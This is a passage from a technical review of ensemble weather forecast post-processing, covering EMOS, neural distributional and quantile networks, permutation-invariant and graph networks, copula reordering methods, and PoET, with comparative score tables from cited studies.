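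The gap shrank because a raw score combines two kinds of error. One kind is systematic, such as winds that are always too weak at a sheltered station or a spread that is always too small. The other comes from not knowing what the weather will do, for example when a storm will arrive. Statistical correction removes much of the first kind but cannot supply missing information about the weather.

If every AIFS member at a station predicted exactly 70% of the wind speed of a matching IFS member, the raw AIFS could score much worse. But EMOS would fit larger coefficients to its mean and variance, and the two corrected forecasts would be identical. The gap in scores after correction is therefore a better measure of the difference in information than the gap between the raw scores.

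Kocsis and Baran suggest that the AIFS's coarser grid partly explains the gap between the raw forecasts. Much of the error from poorly resolved hills and coastlines is the same from day to day, so post-processing can correct it using a station's own measurements. A finer grid may still help predict day-to-day changes in the first few days. At long lead times the gap would narrow anyway, because both corrected forecasts move towards the station's usual winds.

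The results also differ by region, which the overall scores do not show. After EMOS, the AIFS was better than the IFS at more tropical stations than it was worse, at every lead time. On day 10 the AIFS was significantly better at 14.0% of tropical stations and the IFS at 5.0%. The worldwide average mostly reflects stations north of the tropics, where most of the stations are and where the IFS had its clearest lead in the first days.

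Each correction method was better on some measures. EMOS had the lower average CRPS up to day 7, although its advantage was significant only in the first three or four days. Quantile regression had flatter rank histograms and better coverage. It was also significantly better at forecasting the 5% quantile at all lead times, and the 95% quantile after day 7. EMOS probably benefited from using separate coefficients for each station, and quantile regression from not being tied to the shape of a truncated normal.

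These results come from a single autumn (spring in the southern hemisphere), and ECMWF upgraded both systems in May 2026, so the size of the gaps may have changed. Kocsis and Baran used only simple methods because five months of data was too little to train a neural network with many more inputs.

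## Networks that read the members and return a distribution

A neural network trained on several years of past forecasts can replace the linear formulas of EMOS. It can combine dozens of weather variables, and some designs take every ensemble member as input instead of a mean and a variance.

### The distributional regression network

In *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, Rasp and Lerch (2018) built what they believed to be the first neural network for ensemble post-processing. Researchers now call it the distributional regression network (DRN) and still use it as a benchmark for newer designs. Like EMOS, it returns the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, but it computes them with a neural network.

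The network first turns the inputs x₁ to xₚ into a set of intermediate values, called a hidden layer. Each one is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with zero in place of any negative result:

hⱼ = max(0, wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼₚxₚ + bⱼ)

Two weighted sums of the hⱼ then give μ and σ. Without the maximum, the calculation would reduce to a linear formula much like EMOS. The maximum allows the effect of one input to depend on the others. For example, a forecast of clear skies can lower the expected temperature in a sheltered valley but leave it unchanged on the coast.

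Training starts from random weights. For each of many batches of past forecasts, it calculates the average CRPS, using the exact formula for a normal distribution, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score. Since the result depends partly on the random start, Rasp and Lerch trained ten networks and averaged their outputs.

A later version of the DRN, in *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025), shows the link with EMOS more directly. Its network outputs four numbers, a, b, c and d, which set the forecast distribution:

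μ = a + bx̄ and σ = exp(c + d log s)

Here x̄ and s are the ensemble's mean and standard deviation. The coefficients are the same kind as in EMOS, but EMOS keeps them fixed once fitted, while the network computes new ones for each forecast.

Rasp and Lerch gave their network the ensemble mean and standard deviation of 18 weather variables, including temperature, cloud cover, humidity and radiation. They added each station's position and height, and the height of the ground in the weather model at that point. The network also had a station embedding, a short list of numbers for each station that training adjusts along with the weights. Two numbers per station were enough. The embedding lets a single network learn from all stations and still correct the forecasts for each one differently.

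They tested 48-hour temperature forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble at 499 German stations in 2016. By adding one ingredient at a time, they could measure what each contributed:

| Model | Average CRPS (°C), trained on 2015 | Average CRPS (°C), trained on 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| EMOS, same coefficients everywhere | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| EMOS, separate coefficients per station | 0.90 | 0.90 |
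| Linear network, temperature only | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Linear network with station embedding | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Linear network with extra variables | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Linear network with both | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Network with both and a hidden layer | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| EMOS per station, with selected extra variables | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Quantile regression forest per station | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The hidden layer lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.78 when the network had both the extra variables and the embedding. It brought no improvement with temperature forecasts alone, so it helps by combining different kinds of information. It also needs more data, since the full network improved by about 5% with the longer training period while the linear networks hardly changed.

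Much of the network's lead over ordinary EMOS comes from the extra variables. An EMOS extended with these variables came within 3% of the network's score. It is fitted by boosting, which at each step makes a small adjustment to the coefficient of the most useful predictor. The full network was the best method at 73.5% of stations, but methods fitted to a single station tended to do better on the coast and offshore, where errors are more local.

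A network can do worse than EMOS if its only inputs are the ensemble mean and standard deviation. In *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (Lakatos, 2026), a DRN with only these inputs could not distinguish one station from another. EMOS fitted separately to each station had a 14.7% lower CRPS for temperature and a 26.8% lower CRPS for wind speed. With 41 predictors for temperature, the DRN and boosted EMOS had almost the same CRPS, at 0.790 and 0.782.

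The DRN also works for other variables. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* compares eight methods at 175 German stations, using a distribution that cannot go below zero. The DRN had an average CRPS of 0.84 m/s, compared with 0.95 for EMOS and 0.87 for quantile regression forests. Most of the gain was in sharpness. The DRN's 90% intervals were 5.05 m/s wide on average, compared with 5.94 m/s for EMOS, and both covered slightly more than 90% of the observations. Larger networks have brought little benefit. *Bivariate Postprocessing of Wind Vectors* (2026) extends the DRN to both components of the wind, and one hidden layer was again enough.

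### Distributions without a fixed shape

A DRN still needs someone to choose a family of distributions. The Bernstein quantile network, which Bremnes introduced in 2020, avoids this by returning a function Q(τ) that gives the quantile at any level τ:

Q(τ) = α₀B₀(τ) + … + α_dB_d(τ), with Bₗ(τ) = (d choose l) τˡ(1 − τ)ᵈ⁻ˡ

The network outputs the coefficients α₀ to α_d. The Bernstein polynomials Bₗ are fixed and add up to 1 at every τ, so each quantile is a weighted average of the coefficients. The weight moves from the first coefficient to the last as τ rises from 0 to 1.

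With d = 2 and coefficients of 5, 8 and 15 m/s, the weights at τ = 0.5 are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which gives a median of 9 m/s. The quantiles at τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.9 are 5.6 and 13.6 m/s, so the distribution has a longer upper tail, as is usual for wind speed. A higher degree d allows more complex shapes, including two peaks.

If the coefficients never decrease, neither do the quantiles, so they cannot cross as they can in ordinary quantile regression. In the wind gust comparison, the network output the steps between successive coefficients, and a final function made every step positive. The CRPS has no convenient exact formula for this distribution, so training minimised the average pinball loss at 99 levels, from 1% to 99%. With degree 12, the Bernstein network matched the DRN's CRPS of 0.84, and its 90.5% intervals covered 90.4% of the observations. Its weakness is that the distribution cannot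 extend beyond the first and last coefficients, so the forecast in the example gives zero probability to a gust above 15 m/s.

*Ensemble weather forecast post-processing with a flexible probabilistic neural network approach* (Mlakar, Merše and Faganeli Pucer, 2023) uses another flexible distribution, a normalizing flow. Its network, ANET2, outputs the shape of an increasing function T that converts temperatures to the scale of a standard normal distribution. The probability of a temperature below x is then Φ(T(x)). If T(10) = −1, T(12) = 0 and T(16) = 1, the median is 12 °C, and the chances of a temperature below 10 °C and of one above 16 °C are each 16%. EMOS for temperature is the special case in which T is a straight line, (x − μ)/σ.

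ANET2 builds T by applying four smooth curves in succession, each defined by five points. Training uses maximum likelihood. For an observation y, and leaving out a constant, the loss is

T(y)²/2 − ln T′(y)

The first term grows when y is far into the tail. The second improves the score when T is steep at y, that is, when the forecast concentrates its probability there.

Mlakar and colleagues compared three forms of output distribution using the same network, which covered 229 European stations and all lead times up to five days. The average CRPS was 0.940 °C for a normal distribution, 0.935 °C for Bernstein polynomials and 0.923 °C for a normalizing flow. The flow was best at 204 stations and had the flattest rank histogram, while the normal distribution's histogram had a hump between the 20th and 40th percentiles. The flow took 36 seconds to correct 167,170 forecasts, compared with 3 seconds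 for the normal distribution.

A flexible shape gains less than 2% here, much less than Rasp and Lerch gained from extra variables and station embeddings. Temperature is an easy case, though, because its errors are already close to normal.

### Reading members in any order

ANET2 uses only the mean and variance of the ensemble, which can be the same for a tight group of members with a few outliers as for a broad, even spread. A network that reads each member could tell these cases apart, but its output should not depend on the order of the members, because a member's number usually means nothing unless it marks an unperturbed control run. Member 7 today has no special connection with member 7 yesterday.

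An ordinary network layer has a separate weight for each input position. Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, feed the temperatures of all 51 ECMWF members into such a layer. Swapping two members generally changes the forecast, unless training happens to give both positions the same weights. The layer also requires exactly 51 members.

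The original Bernstein network sorted the members from lowest to highest, which solves the ordering problem for a single variable. With several variables, sorting each one separately would break up the scenarios, because the lowest temperature could end up next to the lowest cloud cover even if they came from different members. The network would also still need a fixed number of members.

Höhlein, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Postprocessing of Ensemble Weather Forecasts Using Permutation-invariant Neural Networks*, tested two designs that avoid both problems. "Permutation-invariant" means that reordering the members leaves the forecast unchanged. Set pooling, also known as Deep Sets, achieves this in three steps: it encodes each member, averages the results and decodes the average. In its basic form,

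θ = ρ( (1/M) Σₘ φ(xₘ) )

Here xₘ contains all the weather variables of member m. The encoder φ is a small network, the same for every member, that turns xₘ into a list of features. The decoder ρ is another network that turns the averaged features into θ, the parameters of the forecast distribution. Because the features are averaged, the order of the members does not affect θ, and the ensemble can have any number of members.

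EMOS is again a special case. If φ returns x and x², the averages for the five-member example, 11 to 13 °C, are 12 and 144.5. The decoder can subtract 12² from 144.5 to get a variance of 0.5, or 0.625 after the usual sample correction. But training determines which features φ computes, and φ could instead return 1 for members with both a clear sky and light wind, and 0 for the rest. The average would then be the share of members with both, which separate means of cloud cover and wind speed cannot provide.

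Höhlein and colleagues pooled the members with a weighted average whose weights depend on the members' features, but found that the type of pooling made little difference.

In set pooling, information from different members comes together only in the average. The other design, the set transformer, compares members earlier. For each member it computes three lists of numbers, called a query q, a key k and a value v. It then replaces the features of member m with a weighted average over all members:

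new features of member m = Σₙ aₘₙvₙ, with aₘₙ proportional to exp(qₘ·kₙ/√D)

D is the length of the lists, and the weights aₘₙ add up to 1 for each m. The better the query of member m matches the key of member n, the more member n contributes. After this operation, called attention, the features of a member that brings a cold front through early can also reflect how many others do the same. Höhlein and colleagues stacked three such blocks, each with eight parallel sets of weights, then pooled the members and computed θ.

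Reordering the members before an attention block only reorders its outputs, and the pooling then removes the order. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) uses a set transformer for the same reasons in a related task, updating an ensemble with new observations. Attention can also produce corrected members instead of a distribution, as in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*.

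### Testing whether the members help

Höhlein and colleagues tested each design with two types of output, a truncated logistic distribution (as in the DRN for gusts) and Bernstein polynomials. They compared the four resulting networks with a DRN and a Bernstein network that received only the ensemble mean and standard deviation of the variable to be corrected, and the ensemble means of the other variables. All six networks had the same extra variables and station information, so any difference in performance should come mainly from how they used the ensemble.

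The first test used the data from the wind gust comparison, which came from a 20-member German ensemble with a 2.8 km grid and 61 weather variables. The networks were trained on data from 2010 to 2015 and made forecasts for 2016. A calibrated prediction interval would contain 90.5% of the observations.

| Method | CRPS, 6 hours (m/s) | Coverage, 6 hours | Interval width, 6 hours (m/s) | CRPS, 12 hours (m/s) | CRPS, 18 hours (m/s) |
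|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.31 | 43.2% | 2.37 | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| EMOS | 0.88 | 92.8% | 5.58 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| DRN, summaries | 0.79 | 91.4% | 4.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Bernstein, summaries | 0.79 | 90.2% | 4.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Set pooling, logistic | 0.79 | 91.2% | 4.70 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Set pooling, Bernstein | 0.80 | 89.8% | 4.56 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Set transformer, logistic | 0.80 | 91.3% | 4.77 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
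| Set transformer, Bernstein | 0.80 | 90.2% | 4.67 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

At six hours, all the networks improved on EMOS by about 10%, with narrower intervals and coverage closer to the target. But reading every member was no better than reading summaries, and at 12 hours the scores were slightly worse.

The second test used temperature forecasts from EUPPBench, a public benchmark of ECMWF forecasts and station measurements in western and central Europe. Most of its training data are reforecasts, which are forecasts of past dates made with a recent version of the weather model. To save computing, they have only 11 members, while the regular forecasts have 51. Höhlein and colleagues trained the networks on reforecasts for 117 stations, and tested them on reforecasts from 2013 to 2016 and regular forecasts from 2017 and 2018. The average CRPS values, in °C, were:

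| Method | 11 members, 1 day | 11 members, 3 days | 11 members, 5 days | 51 members, 1 day | 51 members, 3 days | 51 members, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.54 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.38 |
| EMOS | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.25 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| DRN, summaries | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.19 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Bernstein, summaries | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.20 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
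| Set pooling, logistic | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.19 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.12 |
| Set pooling, Bernstein | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.19 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.12 |
| Set transformer, logistic | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.19 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Set transformer, Bernstein | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.19 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.13 |

Reading the members helped most clearly at a lead time of one day with 51 members, where the set transformers scored 0.62, about 3% better than the summary networks' 0.64. By comparison, moving from EMOS to the DRN lowered the score by 19%. At longer lead times the two kinds of network were practically equal, and their advantage over EMOS shrank to about 3% by day five.

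The change from 11 to 51 members affected calibration but did not harm the scores. Most networks produced intervals that were too wide. The DRN's one-day intervals covered 97.9% of the observations, against a target of 96.2%, and the logistic set transformer's covered 97.4%. Höhlein and colleagues suspect that the training settings, especially a large step size, were partly responsible. The more reliable mean of a larger ensemble may also have contributed, because the networks had learned how much uncertainty to add to the mean of 11 members.

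Calibration depended more on the type of output than on how the networks read the ensemble. The logistic distributions had tails that were too heavy, and the Bernstein networks had trouble setting their upper and lower limits for temperature.

### Which properties of the ensemble matter

Höhlein and colleagues extended a standard test of input importance to find out what information the networks used. The standard test shuffles one input among the test cases, so that each forecast receives, for example, the cloud cover of another day. The more the score worsens, the more the network depends on that input.

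The extended test keeps one property of the ensemble and scrambles the rest. To test the mean, it ranks all the ensembles for one variable by their mean and divides them into 100 equally large groups. It then shuffles only within each group. A forecast therefore receives an ensemble with nearly the right mean, but with its spread and other details taken from another case. The share of the lost skill that this restores is

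(S_full − S_group) / (S_full − S_original)

where S is the average CRPS after full shuffling, after shuffling within groups, or with the original data. Suppose the CRPS is 0.80 originally, 1.20 after full shuffling and 0.84 after shuffling within groups. Keeping the mean then restores 0.36 of the lost 0.40, or 90%. They repeated the test for the minimum, maximum, standard deviation, range and several other statistics.

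For many of the extra variables, keeping the mean restored almost all the skill, but for wind at about 1.5 km above the ground it restored much of the skill, not all. For the gust forecasts themselves, no single statistic was enough, so the networks used more than one property of that ensemble. The same was true of temperature forecasts at a lead time of one day, but the mean came closer to being enough at longer lead times.

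This fits the equal scores, because a DRN has both the mean and the standard deviation of the main variable and can do well even where neither would be enough alone. Höhlein and colleagues conclude that a few properties of the ensemble carry most of the relevant information. Their test is limited because many statistics overlap, so keeping the mean also preserves much of the information in the minimum and maximum. It also measures only what a trained network uses, and the ensemble may contain useful details that the network did not learn to extract.

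Mlakar and colleagues also found that ANET2 performed as well with only the ensemble mean and variance as inputs as it did when reading every member, or slightly better. Adding the minimum, maximum and median did not help. Their earlier network, ANET1, which encodes every member and computes a weighted average, had a CRPS of 0.988, while ANET2 with the same normal output but only the mean and variance as inputs scored 0.940. They had also improved the training between versions, so the change in inputs may not account for all of the difference.

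Even the ensemble's spread may contribute little to the prediction. In Rasp and Lerch's data, the standard deviation of the raw ensemble had a correlation of only 0.15 with the forecast error, and their network made little use of it. The network raised the spread-error ratio from 0.51 to 0.95, mostly by adding a similar amount of spread each day. In the wind gust comparison, leaving out the standard deviations of the extra variables improved the networks. *Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature predictions via deep learning* (2024) applies distributional and Bernstein networks to a single forecast rather than an ensemble.

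Höhlein and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing gain. There may be too little training data, or the ensembles may be too small, for a network to learn how finer details relate to the weather. Alternatively, the ensembles may not represent those details realistically, in which case no network could benefit from them. More reforecasts would help with the first problem, but only a better ensemble would help with the second. Höhlein and colleagues suggest distinguishing between the explanations through experiments with simple simulated systems, which could supply unlimited data.

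For temperature or gusts at a single station, it therefore makes sense to start with summaries and read individual members only if doing so improves the score on held-out data. Networks that read members can also help choose the summaries. Höhlein and colleagues propose training one, seeing which properties it uses, and building a smaller network around them. Reading members may help more with quantities that depend on several variables occurring together, which these tests did not cover. An average score can also hide gains on the few days when the members form two distinct groups.

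### Sharing information between stations

All these networks correct each station separately. But if a forecast puts a front in the wrong place, the forecasts for neighbouring stations may contain useful information. *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (Feik, Lerch and Stühmer, 2024) uses a graph network to share this information between stations.

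Each node of the graph holds one member's forecast for one station, and links connect nodes at the same station or at stations within 100 km of each other. In each round, every node updates its features using those of the nodes linked to it, and attention weights determine how much each linked node counts. After one or two rounds, set pooling combines the members at each station into the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. Training minimises the CRPS.

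Feik and colleagues trained their network on EUPPBench reforecasts and tested it on the 51-member forecasts from 2017 and 2018, at up to 122 stations. Because training used 11 members, they fed the 51 members to the network in groups of 10 or 11 and averaged the results. They also tested versions without links between stations or without separate members. The target coverage for the prediction intervals was 96.2%.

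| Model | CRPS, 1 day (°C) | CRPS, 3 days (°C) | CRPS, 5 days (°C) | Coverage, 1 day | Coverage, 3 days | Coverage, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRN | 0.61 | 0.79 | 1.11 | 94.9% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Graph, summaries only | 0.62 | 0.79 | 1.10 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| Set pooling, no links between stations | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.14 | 95.7% | 89.9% | 77.8% |
| Graph with members | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.09 | 95.0% | 96.4% | 96.8% |

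The full graph network improved on the DRN by 1 to 2% on average, and by up to about 14% at individual stations. The improvement was statistically significant at 38% of stations on day one, 14% on day three and 11% on day five. Neither the graph nor the set pooling gave a consistent gain alone. The graph of summaries performed about as well as the DRN, and set pooling without links did worse on day five.

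The set-pooling result also shows that CRPS alone is not enough to judge a network. On day five, the set-pooling network's CRPS was less than 3% worse than the DRN's, but its intervals missed 22% of the observations when they should have missed 4%. Its intervals were 4.6 °C wide on average, barely wider than on day one, while the DRN's had widened to 8.0 °C. Set pooling itself is probably not the cause, because the versions that Höhlein and colleagues trained on the same benchmark covered 97 to 98% of the observations on day five.

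Lakatos found a similar benefit for temperature with a simpler graph of German stations. At stations with past observations, the graph network had a CRPS of 0.769, compared with 0.790 for the DRN, when both used the full set of predictors. A transformer that compared all stations, without a fixed graph, reached 0.760. At stations without past observations, the graph network had no advantage over the DRN. For wind speed, its average absolute error was 11% larger than the DRN's, but it had trained on only about one year of data, compared with nine for the DRN.

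A graph network uses information from neighbouring stations but returns a separate distribution for each station, so it does not provide the joint distribution needed in the earlier example of two valleys that feed one river.

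## Networks that correct whole maps and return scenarios

A separate distribution for each place and hour is enough for a user with one location and one decision. But a flood forecast depends on rain in every valley that feeds the river, and a power-grid forecast depends on wind at many wind farms over many hours. Both need the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of weather across those places and times.

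### What separate distributions leave out

Suppose two valleys each have a 40% chance of more than 20 mm of rain tomorrow, and both probabilities are correct. If the same storms always hit both valleys, the chance of this much rain in both is also 40%, but a forecaster who treats the valleys as independent gets 16%. If opening a flood basin is worthwhile whenever the chance of this much rain in both exceeds 25%, authorities who rely on the 16% forecast will leave it closed when they should open it. Checking calibration in each valley separately would not reveal the mistake, because each valley's forecast is correct.

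The error can be larger for a power grid. Suppose that 100 wind farms each have a forecast error with a standard deviation of 20 MW. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total error has a standard deviation of 200 MW. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the total error is about 1,420 MW, so the operator needs far more reserve power.

Each raw ensemble member is a complete simulation, so it contains information about these relationships. Correcting each value separately and then drawing from the results at random destroys that information. Estimating every relationship from scratch is not feasible, because five variables on a grid of 500 by 500 points, at ten heights and 72 lead times, make 900 million quantities (Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2013, *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble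 Copula Coupling*).

### Reordering the corrected values

The classical repairs keep the separate corrections and add the relationships afterwards. They rely on Sklar's theorem, a result from 1959, by which any joint distribution function F can be written as

F(y₁, …, y_L) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_L(y_L))

F₁ to F_L are the separate distributions, which EMOS or a neural network can supply. The function C, called a copula, describes how the quantities vary together.

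Ensemble copula coupling (ECC) takes the copula from the raw ensemble. It first corrects each place, hour and variable separately. From each corrected distribution it takes as many values as there are members, usually the quantiles at levels 1/(M + 1) to M/(M + 1). It then assigns these values to the members in the order of their raw forecasts, so the member with the most rain in a valley still has the most rain there. With five members, the two valleys might look like this:

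| Member | Raw rain, A (mm) | Raw rain, B (mm) | Corrected rain, A (mm) | Corrected rain, B (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 30 | 21 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 14 | 12 |

Two of the five corrected values exceed 20 mm in each valley. These go to members 2 and 4, which were the wettest in both valleys, so the chance of heavy rain in both at once is 40%.

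Another version of ECC finds each raw value's percentile in a smooth distribution fitted to the members, then takes the value at the same percentile of the corrected distribution. If both distributions are normal, this only shifts and rescales the ensemble, as in linear member-by-member correction. Schefzik and colleagues found that the version with evenly spaced quantiles scored best.

To compare joint forecasts they used the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities:

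ES = (1/M) Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − y‖ − (1/(2M²)) Σⱼ Σₖ ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖

Here xⱼ and y are lists of values, such as the pressure in three cities, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists. A lower score is better.

Schefzik and colleagues tested ECC for a year on ECMWF's 50-member ensemble at airports in Berlin, Frankfurt and Hamburg, using Bayesian model averaging for the separate corrections. For sea-level pressure two days ahead, the energy score was 1.478 for the raw ensemble and 1.473 after correction with independent draws. Restoring the order with ECC lowered it to 1.428, so most of the gain came from making the cities vary together again. For temperature, ECC made almost no difference (1.927 compared with 1.929), because temperature errors are nearly unrelated over distances of 250 to 400 km. The relationships between errors matter more for neighbouring places. In a one-day forecast for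 1,221 grid cells over Germany and its surroundings, independent draws gave noisy, incoherent maps, while ECC kept the spatial patterns of the raw members.

The Schaake shuffle, which Clark and colleagues introduced in 2004, takes the order from past observations instead. It selects one past date for each scenario and gives the scenario that date's ranks. Suppose that, among five past dates, the wettest at A ranked second at B, the second-wettest at A ranked third at B, and the wettest at B ranked third at A. With the corrected values above, only one of the five scenarios then has more than 20 mm in both valleys, so the joint probability is 20%.

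ECC fails when the raw members have the wrong relationships. If a coarse model carries rain across a ridge that blocks it in reality, the corrected scenarios will also be wet on both sides. In a small ensemble, much of the members' order is due to chance, and ECC cannot return more scenarios than there are raw members. ECC also usually breaks ties at random. If 40 of 50 members forecast no rain in a valley and the corrected forecast is wetter than the raw one, some of the added rain goes to arbitrary members.

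The Schaake shuffle can produce more scenarios if the archive is long enough, but its standard form does not account for today's weather. If broad fronts dominate the archive, the shuffle will link the valleys too closely on a day of scattered thunderstorms. *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) addresses this by choosing past dates whose ensemble forecasts resembled the current one.

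Neither ECC nor the Schaake shuffle is always better. *Multivariate discrete copulas, with applications in probabilistic weather forecasting* (2015) describes a comparison by Wilks in which the Schaake shuffle performed better in many settings, but the raw ensemble had only 11 members, which put ECC at a disadvantage. Later studies mostly found small differences between the two methods.

A third option, the Gaussian copula, summarises the relationships between places in a table of correlations. It converts each past observation to its PIT value in a corrected forecast distribution, then to the matching value of a standard normal distribution, and calculates the correlations between these normal values. To make a forecast, it draws normal values with the same correlations and converts them back to temperatures or wind speeds. *COBASE* (2025) combines this idea with reordering. Its Gaussian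 version uses the draws only to order the corrected quantiles, as *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) explains.

### Drawing joint samples with a network

The two-step methods cannot easily use extra weather variables when they restore the relationships between stations. A DRN can use cloud cover or humidity to correct each station's forecast, but a Gaussian copula then applies the same correlations every day. Chen, Janke and colleagues (2022), in *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, replaced both steps with one network that generates joint scenarios for a fixed group of stations.

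A linear formula first corrects the mean at each station, using the ensemble means of all the weather variables there. The model then draws ten random numbers from a standard normal distribution. A noise encoder multiplies them by factors that it computes from the ensemble's standard deviations, so the random part can grow on uncertain days. A noise decoder with two hidden layers takes the scaled numbers, the ensemble means and standard deviations, the station locations and the date, and outputs a deviation from the corrected mean at every station. Adding the deviations to the corrected means gives one scenario, and ten new random numbers give another.

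The stations vary together because they share the same ten numbers. If a high value of the first number raises the temperature at two stations, both tend to be warm in the same scenarios. The decoder also receives the forecast weather, so it can make this link stronger on some days than on others. During training, the model generates 50 scenarios for each past date, and the energy score compares them with the observations at all stations together. A wrong relationship between stations therefore raises the loss even if each station's distribution is right.

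Chen and colleagues tested 48-hour forecasts at German stations in 2016, after training on 2007 to 2014. They repeated the test for 100 groups of neighbouring stations. Besides the energy score, they used the variogram score, which is lower when differences between pairs of stations have about the right size in the scenarios. The average scores for groups of ten stations were:

| Method | Temperature, energy score | Temperature, variogram score | Wind speed, energy score | Wind speed, variogram score |
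|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 4.22 | 39.0 | 3.67 | 39.7 |
| EMOS + ECC | 3.37 | 22.6 | 2.55 | 20.2 |
| EMOS + Gaussian copula | 3.37 | 21.0 | 2.53 | 19.0 |
| DRN + ECC | 2.91 | 19.5 | 2.31 | 18.0 |
| DRN + Gaussian copula | 2.90 | 18.0 | 2.30 | 16.9 |
| Generative model | 2.91 | 16.9 | 2.16 | 15.4 |

For temperature, the generative model's advantage came from modelling the relationships between stations. Its average CRPS at single stations was slightly worse than the DRN's (0.79 compared with 0.76), but it had the best variogram score. For wind speed, it also had a better CRPS at single stations (0.54 compared with 0.58), which explains part of its lead in the joint scores.

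Without the extra variables, and with only forecasts of the target variable as input, the generative model still beat the two EMOS combinations but no longer beat the two with a DRN. The Gaussian copula had better variogram scores than ECC throughout. The raw forecasts came on a grid with points up to about 55 km apart, so neighbouring stations often had similar raw values, and ECC may have made their corrected forecasts too strongly correlated.

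The model can generate any number of scenarios, and using several hundred instead of 50 improved the typical score by up to about 1.5%. Training ten networks covering 20 stations takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. However, the scenarios are new samples rather than corrected members, so scenario 7 has no connection with raw member 7. A user cannot combine it with that member's rain or follow it into the next day unless the model also generates rain and the next day's values. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, also found that generative models of this kind were not calibrated for extreme wind speeds.

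### Correcting spread and bias on a global map

A global map with points every half degree has about 260,000 points for each variable, far more than a group of 20 stations. Convolutional networks, which researchers first developed for images, can handle such maps. They apply the same small set of weights at every point to compute new features from the surrounding values. Because the weights are shared, the network needs few of them and can learn a pattern in one region and recognise it in another.

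Grönquist, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, gave convolutional networks five members of ECMWF's ten-member reforecasts. One network used these five to estimate the spread of all ten. For temperature at about 1.5 km above sea level, its typical error was 16.4% smaller than the error from using the five members' own spread as the estimate.

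A second network corrected the bias of the ensemble mean. Biases depend on local features such as mountains and coasts, which a network cannot represent well with the same weights at every grid point. The last layer therefore had separate weights for each point. The network reduced the error of the ensemble-mean temperature by 7.9%.

They then combined the two, retraining the spread network to minimise the CRPS against reanalysis. For 48-hour temperature forecasts in 2016 and 2017, the corrected five-member ensemble had a CRPS 14.5% lower than the raw five members and 11.0% lower than all ten. EMOS lowered the CRPS of the raw five members by 5.5%. These results suggested that a weather centre could run fewer members and use the saved computing for a finer grid.

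The networks used the surrounding weather to correct each grid point's forecast, which they returned as a mean and a standard deviation. They did not return scenarios, so a flood forecaster would still have to restore the relationships between points with a method such as ECC.

### PoET: correcting every member together

Researchers at ECMWF and Microsoft developed PoET (Post-processing of Ensembles with Transformers), which returns corrected ensemble members. *Improving medium-range ensemble weather forecasts with hierarchical ensemble transformers* (Ben Bouallègue, Weyn and colleagues, 2023) describes how it combines a convolutional network with attention across the ensemble.

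To correct a temperature forecast, the network takes in nine global maps for each member. Six come from the member's forecast, including temperature near the ground and higher up, winds and cloud cover. The other three, the same for all members, show ground height, land and sea, and incoming sunlight. Convolutions with the same weights for every member turn the maps into features.

An attention layer then compares the members. As in the set transformer, it computes a query, a key and a value for each member, but here each of these is a stack of maps. The layer determines how much member 3 should draw on member 8 by multiplying the query of member 3 by the key of member 8 at each point and summing the products over the globe. After scaling, this gives a single weight for the pair. The layer then adds a weighted combination of all the members' values to member 3's existing features. It does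 this with several sets of weights in parallel, so members can share different kinds of information.

Next, the network reduces the resolution of the feature maps and repeats the convolutions and attention on the coarser maps, where each point represents a larger area. After three levels, it scales the maps up again and restores fine detail that it saved while reducing them. This design is called a U-Net. The last step produces one corrected temperature map for each member.

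The set transformer pools its members into one distribution in its last step, whereas PoET returns as many members as it receives. Each corrected member also still corresponds to a particular raw member. In an example forecast, each corrected member differed less from its own raw version than from the other raw members, once the change in the ensemble mean was removed. A user can therefore follow a corrected member through time, or use its temperatures and rain together.

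PoET's training loss is the CRPS, calculated separately at each grid point. Unlike the energy score, this loss does not directly penalise wrong relationships between forecast values at different places, so PoET depends largely on the raw ensemble members for realistic spatial patterns.

### What PoET gained

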